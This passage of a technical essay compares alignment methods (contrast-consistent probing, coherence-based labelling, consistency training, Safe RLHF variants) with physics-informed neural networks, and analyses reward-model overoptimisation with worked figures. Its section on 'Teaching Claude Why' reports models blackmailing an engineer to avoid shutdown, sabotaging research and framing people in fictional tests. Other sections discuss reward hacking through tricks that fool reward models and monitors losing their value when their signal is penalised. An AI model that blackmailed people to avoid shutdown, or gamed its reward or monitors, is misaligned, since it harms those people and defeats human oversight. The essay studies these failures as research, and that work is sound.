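4. Compute $p=\sigma(\theta\cdot\phi+b)$ for each text, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result should be the probability that the text is true.
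5. Adjust $\theta$ and $b$ to reduce the average over all questions of

$$\bigl(p_{\text{yes}}-(1-p_{\text{no}})\bigr)^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

6. Average $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $1-p_{\text{no}}$, and sort the questions into two groups according to whether the result is above 0.5.

The first term is the squared residual of the rule that the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe can make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time. The second term rules out that solution by pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. With both terms, the best constant output is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.2, while a consistent and confident probe can bring the loss close to zero.

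The loss does not determine which group of questions has the answer "yes". Swapping $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ everywhere reverses every answer and leaves the loss unchanged, much as $u$ and $-u$ had the same residual in the eikonal equation. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to the groups and reported the more accurate one. They also suggested a way to decide without labels, using the fact that joining two statements with opposite truth values with "and" must give a false statement.

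CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after a correction that made both answers equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues placed absurd answers to other questions before each prompt. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Placing correct answers there had a similar effect on the models, so the test is weak evidence that CCS works when a model imitates falsehoods. The test did not cover deliberate deception.

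### Other features with zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth also satisfy this condition. Suppose a probe outputs $p_{\text{yes}}=h$ and $p_{\text{no}}=1-h$, where $h$ is any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The first term of the loss is then $(h-h)^2=0$, and the second is also zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions an animal.

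| Question | Truth probe: $p_{\text{yes}}$, $p_{\text{no}}$ | Animal probe: $p_{\text{yes}}$, $p_{\text{no}}$ | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 equal to 5? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Do fish have feathers? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The animal probe answers two of the four questions wrongly, and reversing its answers still leaves two wrong. All 16 ways to answer the four yes-no questions have zero loss.

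The same is true of imperfect probes. With $p_{\text{yes}}=0.8$ and $p_{\text{no}}=0.1$, the loss is $0.01+0.01=0.02$. Swapping the two numbers for this question alone reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues proved an equivalent result for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

These theorems show that false probes exist, but not that CCS can represent or find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which excludes some sets of answers. Step 3 excludes others by making the average of $\theta\cdot\phi$ equal for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The probe therefore cannot score every "Yes" text above its "No" partner, so it cannot answer "yes" to every training question. This is helpful unless "yes" is the correct answer to all of them.

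Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS finds false probes in practice. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting parameters, had learned to distinguish the two words.

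A more realistic version gave a character, Alice, an opinion that was again chosen at random, and stated it before asking about the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

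Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answers, but the CCS loss did not select them. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant to Alice's opinion, which had an effect only after the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than tracking her beliefs.

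More consistency conditions would exclude crude distractions such as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more conditions would be enough to identify the truth, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Collin Burns had argued that a model contains few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

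### What the contrast pairs contribute

If the loss doesn't single out truth, the pairs of texts are the most likely reason CCS was often accurate. The texts in a pair differ only in the answer, so once step 3 has removed the effect of the answer's wording, truth is one of the main remaining differences. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA does not use the consistency condition, yet it was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS.

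Scott Emmons concluded from these figures that much of the probes' accuracy comes from the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree, and found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with their accuracy would. The designer's choice of questions and wording therefore supplies much of the information about truth, but it can also mislead. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when Chinchilla was told to interpret each question literally, but a user without the answers could not have known which wording to choose.

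*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the pairs into clusters and doing step 3 separately in each. This can remove a feature that differs between clusters, but the most prominent remaining feature still may not be truth.

### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger condition called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). The labels must not contradict one another, and the model must also be able to predict each label from the others. For a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

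$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labels})-I,$$

where $I$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight.

Contradictory labels can outscore the intended ones despite a penalty for contradictions. Suppose a model labels four claims, which are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and two similar claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The intended labels are false, true, false, true. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 when shown the other three claims with their labels, the logarithms add up to $-0.42$. If all four labels are "true", the repeated pattern may raise each probability to 0.99 and the sum to $-0.04$. With $\alpha=50$, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the intended labels score $-21$. The all-true labels score $-6$, which is $-2$ from the probabilities minus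 4 for two contradictory pairs that the formula counts twice each.

Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they repair them directly. This makes consistency closer to a hard constraint.

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
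3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and keep the combination with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2. When the search ends, train the model on the resulting labels.

The table compares this with training on existing labels. These were trusted benchmark labels, except in the third row, where they came from individual human annotators.

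| Task | Existing labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judge answers that may repeat misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

On the last task, human annotators were only 60% accurate, so ICM can draw out an ability that people lack. It can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to connect with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, also lists long inputs as a limitation, because the labelled examples have to fit into the prompt. Wen and colleagues built a variant that avoids this by retraining the model instead.

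Later work suggests that these benchmarks were easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. These examples alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompts without examples and prompts with many correctly labelled ones. They show the model what kind of task it faces, without indicating which answers are right. On the maths and response tasks, training a model on its own first answers, after removing contradictions, came close to training on correct labels. Consistency can therefore help when the model's first answers are already informative.

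The misconceptions benchmark may also have leaked the answers. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, its consistency rule specified which responses to a question had the same ground-truth label. If several cities proposed as answers to one question share a label and one is obviously wrong, the others must be wrong too.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the response task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for people who don't have them.

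*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to generate examples of different groups' values, and then steers a model towards a chosen group. This suggests that incompatible sets of labels can each be coherent, so coherence alone does not determine which one is right.

### Consistency between prompts

Consistency training has a more modest aim. Many models are sycophantic, meaning they change a correct answer to agree with the user. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of training a model to answer as if the user's opinion were absent.

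In the first, the model answers a plain question, and training then teaches it to give the same response when the prompt also contains a user's wrong suggestion. The second version compares activations instead of responses. It reduces the average of

$$\lVert h_\theta(\text{prompt with suggestion})-h_{\text{initial}}(\text{plain prompt})\rVert^2$$

over the model's layers and the part of the text that the two prompts share at the end. Here $h$ stands for the activations, and "initial" refers to the model before training.

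The fixed target is important because if both sides could change, a model that gave every prompt the same response would have zero loss. Fitted Q-evaluation used a frozen copy of its network for a similar reason.

Training on responses and training on activations reduced sycophancy about equally well in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the models tested, training on responses reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, more than training on activations did.

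The training cannot correct a wrong answer to the plain question. If that answer contains a common misconception, so does the training target, and a perfectly trained model will repeat the misconception whatever the user suggests. Irpan and colleagues therefore describe the method as making existing good behaviour more robust, not as teaching new behaviour.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Forecasts offer a better test of whether consistency goes with accuracy, because events eventually reveal the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event $A$ and its negation, this profit is

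$$-2\log\Bigl(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(\text{not }A))}+\sqrt{(1-P(A))\,P(\text{not }A)}\Bigr).$$

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6.

They then compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table gives the correlations across forecasters. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

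| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B\text{ given }A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Equal forecasts for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on $P(A\text{ or }B)$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The second row is the condition that CCS penalises, and on the news questions it was related to accuracy in the wrong direction. A forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies it exactly, with a Brier score of 0.25. The same forecaster fails the first row's check on conditional probabilities, because $0.5\times0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help to explain why that check was more informative.

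The correlations do not show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested only a limited selection of models. They also tried to make forecasts more consistent by asking related questions and adjusting the answers to remove the trader's profit. This reduced violations of the checks they had optimised, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or forecast accuracy.

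Any probability distribution over possible futures passes all ten checks, including one that treats unrelated events as independent coin tosses. Violations can therefore show that a forecaster is unreliable, but passing every check doesn't show that its forecasts are good.

### What would single out the true answer?

One starting value was enough to single out the decay equation's solution because the equation links each moment to the next. The CCS condition links a question only to its own negation, so a trusted answer to one question does not determine the answers to others unless the form of the probe and the model's activations connect them.

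Some gaps can be closed with very little extra information. If a probe has split questions into two groups with 70% accuracy, and only the choice of which group means "yes" is missing, then trusted answers to 25 randomly chosen questions would settle that choice correctly about 98% of the time. A few labels can also rule out unrelated features, because a feature that has nothing to do with truth would match the labels on 20 random questions only about once in a million cases.

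Features that usually agree with the truth are much harder to exclude. A feature that matches the truth on 99% of questions would pass 20 random checks about 82% of the time, and it would take about 300 checks to detect a mismatch with 95% probability. If trusted answers exist only for questions that experts can answer correctly, a probe for what experts believe matches every trusted answer, however many there are. It differs from a probe for truth only on questions where experts are wrong, and nobody has trusted labels for those.

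In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much labels for easy questions help. They trained some probes only on labelled comparisons of numbers, and others on a weighted sum of the loss on those comparisons and the CCS loss on harder, unlabelled questions. The combined loss has the same form as a PINN's, with the labels in place of the boundary values. It sometimes improved results, but no method was reliable in three difficult situations.

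The first was a prominent feature unrelated to truth. When the prompt described a character agreeing with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all methods tracked the speaker's political leaning, even with a prompt for factual correctness.

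The second was unbalanced training data. When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set. Step 3 of CCS makes this likely, since it prevents the probe from giving every training question the same answer. Surprisingly, both methods did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were wrong.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, measuring how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the unsupervised methods never exceeded 75%. A probe trained only on easy labels, those for the number comparisons, reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 67% with one of 8 billion.

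In the third situation, the questions had no objective answer. The methods were about as confident on political value judgements as on maths solutions, so users could not tell these questions apart by the methods' confidence.

None of these experiments shows how many labels are enough. Wen and colleagues come closest to measuring it, with models trained to choose the better of two responses. On Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM gave better results than 512 labelled by people, but worse results than 5,000 labelled by people. Shrivastava and colleagues found that over ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while their unsupervised methods gained little from more data or collapsed. These comparisons measure average accuracy on benchmarks, so they don't show when a rival feature has been excluded.

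Outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether a forecast event happened, can show that everyone was wrong, so they avoid one weakness of expert labels. Paleka and colleagues had such outcomes for 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 from news articles, all of which resolved within a few months. They used the outcomes to measure accuracy and did not test how many a training method would need. For a set of questions that resolve by 2028, they could offer only consistency checks.

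## What changes when the penalty comes from a learned overseer?

Helpfulness has no formula comparable to the rule that two probabilities add up to 1. Developers therefore ask people to judge a model's answers. They then train a second model to predict those judgements and use its scores to train the first model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second model is a learned overseer, and its score replaces the residual.

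### How a score enters training

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. To collect training data, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this rule, the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made. A cost model is trained the same way, except that people choose the more harmful response, so a higher score means more harm.

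Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is harmless when developers only use the scores to rank responses, but it matters when a safety rule compares a score with a fixed limit.

In the next stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

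$$\mathbb E\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of the copy, and $\beta$ is a penalty weight. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the language model generates its own training examples, so they change as it learns. They may stop resembling the responses that people compared.

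A PINN's residual can be computed exactly at any new point, but a reward score is only an estimate of a human judgement. Even if a developer could score every possible response, the highest-scoring one might not be the best. Optimisation makes the reward model's errors matter more, because it favours responses the model overrates as well as good ones.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a system writes 1,000 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Let each score be $S=X+Z$, where $X$ is the response's true quality and $Z$ is the scoring error. $X$ and $Z$ are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so $S$ has variance 2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average, so the winner's average score is $3.24\sqrt2\approx4.6$.

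Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so the winner has an average true quality of about 2.3 and an average error of 2.3. The errors average zero over all the candidates but not over the winners. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula, which for variables with mean zero is

$$\mathbb E[X\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

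If the error has variance 4 instead of 1, the winner's average score rises to 7.2 while its true quality falls to 1.4. A high winning score can therefore indicate a poor reward model.

Selection still helps in this example. A random response has an average quality of 0, and choosing by true quality would give 3.24. Adding candidates also helps, since the highest-scoring of a million responses has an average score of 6.9 and an average quality of 3.4. Noise of this kind makes the chosen response's score overstate its quality, but it never makes selecting from more candidates harmful.

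Rare, large errors can. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10 although its true quality is $-5$.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | −2.2 |

A test on 1,000 random responses would miss the trick about 90% of the time, much as random points can miss a narrow spike in a PINN's residual. A PINN user who evaluates the residual inside the spike will see the violation, but evaluating the reward model on the trick gives a score of 10, which looks like success. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a limited guide to the quality of a model trained with that reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces the distinction between the two through several earlier evaluations.

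### Overoptimisation in experiments

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored its outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise.

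The results followed simple formulas. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n\text{ selection},\qquad d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight above. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

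Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them.

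Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, direct methods and selection among finished responses, and in models of different sizes.

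Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. In their simplified model, the true qualities of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $s$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

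$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates corresponds to a $K$ of about 5.9, so the limit is 3.4 when $s=1$, just above the 3.24 that perfect scores would achieve.

Extra data help slowly because of the logarithm. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37%. The limit on drift should grow no faster than $\log M$, because optimising beyond that mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

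Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. They have not yet tested the law with human judges or with a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

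Developers can also collect new human comparisons as the language model changes, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, which makes quality fall, so new rounds would not remove the ordinary noise in the selection example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining among the main remedies, along with estimates of the reward model's uncertainty about a response.

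### A multiplier on a learned cost

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and safety in one number. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated them by asking crowdworkers to judge the two qualities independently, then training a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model $C$ on the safety judgements. The workers also labelled each response as safe or harmful, and the cost model's loss pushes costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones. These labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful, which comparisons alone cannot do.

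The goal, as they first state it, is to maximise the average reward subject to $C(x,y)\le0$ for every response. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a condition on the average,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[C(x,y)\bigr]+d\le0,$$

where $d$ is a number that the developer chooses to make the limit stricter or looser. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in constrained reinforcement learning for robots.

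Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an open language model. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.5% after the third round. People also rated the final model more helpful than the original. The improvement is evidence for the whole procedure rather than the multiplier alone, because every round used new comparisons and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set.

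A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the multiplier.

The multiplier controls only the learned cost, which is imperfect. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round, and about 85% in the next two. Its choice of the more harmful of two responses matched people's choice about 75% of the time.

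### Limits for each prompt

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can permit harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses with costs of $-10$ and 5. Their average is $-2.5$, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. Making the first response more cautious would allow the second to be worse.

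The RePO method penalises the average of $\max(0,C)$ instead, which is 2.5 in this example and reaches zero only if both responses are safe. It trains on reward alone when a response is safe, and on reward minus a multiple of the cost when it is not. The multiple grows while unsafe responses remain, up to a cap, and never falls. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models.

| Share of safe responses | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
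|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, by the cost model | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B, by GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, by the cost model | 42% | 77% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, by GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | 69% |

RePO did better by both measures. Peng and colleagues take the GPT-4 results as evidence that RePO did not merely overfit the cost model. But the cost model in the table is the one used in training, and its ratings are much more favourable than GPT-4's. Part of this gap comes from the use of different prompts. The gap was already about 20 percentage points before safety training. It grew to 39 points for Alpaca and 31 for Llama after Safe RLHF, and to 24 and 23 after RePO. One would expect the gap to grow if some of the improvement applied only to the cost model or to prompts like those in training.

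Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, kept the average but added a statistical test.

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train the language model to stay below a stricter cost limit than the real one, to leave room for sampling error.
3. Run it on the safety-test prompts and calculate an upper confidence limit for its average cost.
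4. Return the model if this upper limit is low enough. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

With a confidence level of 90%, the procedure should return a model that breaks the limit in at most 10% of runs. It had no failures in 30 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. The guarantee assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The second assumption would fail if people looked for weaknesses.

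The guarantee also depends on where zero falls on the cost scale. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and harmful labels that Safe RLHF uses. Subtracting 10 from every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, but it could turn a failed safety test into a pass. A valid statistical bound on the average learned cost therefore does not by itself bound how often the language model causes harm.

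A third approach, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), uses the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the costs of the trained model and of the original one, and compares them rank by rank. Training must achieve a minimum total improvement, and developers can give the highest costs more weight. With a version that counted only the highest costs, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Another version, which focused on a single rank, averaged only 88% and varied widely between runs.

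This constraint adds up the improvements and leaves out ranks where the trained model is worse. With equal weights, a large improvement among mild responses could satisfy it while the worst responses became more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such reversals vanish, and report that the reversals usually shrink during training.

GPT-4o-mini also compared the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that had not been used to train or choose the models. The version that counted only the highest costs gave the less harmful response in 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 25%, and the rest were ties. Its advantage was much less decisive here than under the cost model.

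### Training on cases and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well safety training carries over to new situations. Earlier tests at Anthropic had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

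The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. They then changed the responses to also discuss the ethical reasons for the choice. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethically difficult situation, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

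| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in difficult situations | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text and did better on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of unethical choices in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on such separate assessments.

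The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude produced the advice by writing a response, comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting it. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers selected the training responses using a learned overseer, the preference model from their RLHF. The results were worse than when they used a language model instructed to check for the unethical option. The researchers think the preference model was badly calibrated for such dilemmas, which most of Claude's earlier safety training had not covered.

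In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table, because the experiment started from a model at an earlier stage of training and measured only blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

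A language model can behave well in dilemmas like those in its training data and badly elsewhere, much as a PINN can have a tiny residual at its collocation points and a large one between them. A test that resembles the training data cannot reveal either problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. More generally, penalising a monitor's signal can make the monitor less informative.

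The comparison is loose. The models in the table learned by imitating text, not by reducing a measured violation, although the researchers report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Training on the first dataset also left the rate at 15% even on dilemmas very similar to the training cases, so the model had not simply fitted those cases and failed elsewhere.

The comparison fits the success of the advice data least well. Those examples resembled the test less than the dilemmas did, yet far fewer of them were enough. A PINN user would not expect to fix an error in one part of a region by adding a few points in another. The penalty on the residual's slope may be a closer counterpart, since it constrains the network near each training point as well as at it. An explanation might similarly teach the model how the right choice changes with circumstances. This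 is speculation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then apply different values to new cases, depending on the earlier documents.

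### What carries over from PINNs

The table covers the four questions in order. An entry counts as shown by experiment if researchers observed it in language models, even if they did not test the comparison with PINNs.

| Question | What transfers | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the condition single out what was meant? | Models with the same alignment training can adopt different values, as Li and colleagues found. | Experiment | A theorem that only one behaviour satisfies the condition |
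| Is it checked everywhere? | Good behaviour on test-like cases may not extend to others, as Kutasov and colleagues found. | Experiment | A known region from which to draw test cases |
| Does a small violation mean a small error? | A better score can go with worse quality, as Gao and colleagues found. | Experiment, with a gold model in place of people | A stability estimate that converts a score into a limit on the true error |
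| Does training reach the right minimum? | A fixed weight can sacrifice one goal to another, as Dai and colleagues found. | Experiment | A known best value, such as the zero loss of an exact solution |
| The same | Training may stall at a poor solution although a much better one exists. | Analogy only | The same |

The lack of a defined region to sample from is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. A PINN user can draw random points from the whole interval or square on which the equation holds, but nobody can list all the conversations a language model will have. Even a large random sample of conversations therefore represents only the source it came from.

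Several remedies for PINNs have counterparts, but none comes with the same guarantees.

| Remedy for a PINN | Counterpart for a learned overseer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new collocation points | Collect new prompts and human comparisons as the model changes | Experiment in Safe RLHF, but combined with other changes |
| Search for the largest residual | Search for prompts that produce harmful responses | Experiment in Safe RLHF, but combined with other changes |
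| Compute the loss at points not used in training | Keep some prompts, judges and audits out of training | Experiment: separate audits exposed the limits of training on test-like dilemmas |
| Replace a fixed weight with a multiplier | Adjust the penalty on the learned cost during training | Experiment in Safe RLHF |
| Limit the size of the network's weights | Limit how far the model drifts from its starting point | Analogy only |
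| Penalise the slope of the residual | Train on reasons as well as choices | Analogy only |
| Bound the residual at every point | No counterpart for all possible responses; a safety test can bound the average learned cost | Experiment, for the average only |

A search for bad cases also needs a judge that does not share the overseer's mistakes. If researchers use the cost model to look for harmful responses, they will miss any that it wrongly gives a low cost. Dai and colleagues sent new responses to crowdworkers, so they did not depend entirely on the cost model, but people can also misjudge a response that merely looks good.

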